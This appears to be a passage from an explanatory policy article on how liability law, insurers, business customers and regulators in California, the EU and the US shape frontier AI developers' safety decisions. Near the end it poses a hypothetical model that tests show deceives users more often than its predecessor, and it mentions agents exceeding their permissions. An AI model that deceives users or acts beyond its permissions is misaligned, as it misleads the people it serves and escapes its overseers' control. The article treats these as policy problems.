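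Lawsuits over chatbots give some evidence that liability affects developers. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company announced parental controls about a week later and introduced them in September. In November Character.AI, which faced several similar suits, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Publicity and pressure from politicians may have mattered as much as the lawsuits. Both companies acted only after the deaths, which is the usual weakness of liability.

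Liability can also discourage testing. A company that runs a test, finds a danger and releases the model anyway has created the best evidence against itself. If it never runs the test, the people suing it must prove that it should have known about the danger. Mandatory testing and lawsuits over ignored results therefore work better together than either does alone. SB 53 provides little of this combination, because people who suffer harm can't sue for the law's penalties, though they can use published test results in an ordinary negligence case.

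A new EU directive makes it easier to claim compensation by treating software as a product for which the maker can be liable without proof of negligence. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers death, injury and damage to property, but not purely financial losses. In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Such a law would have suited what happened to Hugging Face better than rules about release, because Hugging Face was a third party with no contract with OpenAI for the test.

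### Insurers and customers

Insurers can base premiums on safety tests. American nuclear companies jointly own an insurer that takes the institute's ratings into account, so a poorly run plant pays more even before any accident. An insurer could similarly charge less to an AI developer that lets outsiders test its filters.

There is little sign that insurers push frontier developers to act on safety evidence. Late in 2025, according to the *Financial Times*, several large insurers asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting money aside to pay claims themselves, because insurers would not offer enough cover. Insurers price fires and car crashes from long records of past losses. They have no such record for frontier models, and one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.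 Insurers can put pressure on developers by attaching conditions to cover, but they lose that influence if they withdraw. Some specialist insurers do sell policies for errors by AI products, but these are mainly for businesses that use models.

Business customers are better placed to ask questions. Tam advises them to check their contracts with developers for safety and reporting duties, restrict what AI systems may access, and make sure they can switch off autonomous functions. A bank that asks how often an agent exceeds its permissions gives the developer a reason to measure this and to adopt methods that reduce it. The bank has much less reason to ask whether the same model could help a stranger make a virus, because it isn't responsible for the stranger's victims.

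A developer deciding whether to delay a model also has to expect complaints from customers who want a better product now. In September, customers sued four developers, complaining that the companies had agreed to slow down and so had made their subscriptions less valuable.

### How far is it still true that AI has no regulator?

Suppose a large American developer finishes a model in December 2026 and finds that it deceives users more often than its predecessor did. The developer wants to release it anyway.

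In California, a developer whose own test finds deception in a model must publish a summary of any related assessment that its framework required. If the framework contains no commitment about deception, the developer may release the model without further obligation. In Europe, it must have evaluated the model and reduced any systemic risk. The European Commission can investigate and may eventually withdraw the model, but the developer can start selling it first. The developer can also choose whether to let the US federal government examine the model. Federal officials might do nothing, or they might stop the model within days under export controls, and the developer has no published standard for predicting their decision. If the model then harms someone, a court may ask why the company ignored its own test, probably years later.

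Frontier AI had essentially no regulator when Mittelstadt wrote, but Europe now has one, and it would be misleading to say that the United States still has none. No jurisdiction yet has the combination that made drug companies run trials: a known test that the developer must pass before release, and an official who can refuse the release if it fails. The European Commission has most of the necessary powers but uses them after release. The White House has shown that it can refuse a release, but not what evidence would change its decision. In both places, the developer still mainly decides whether to hold back a model on launch day.
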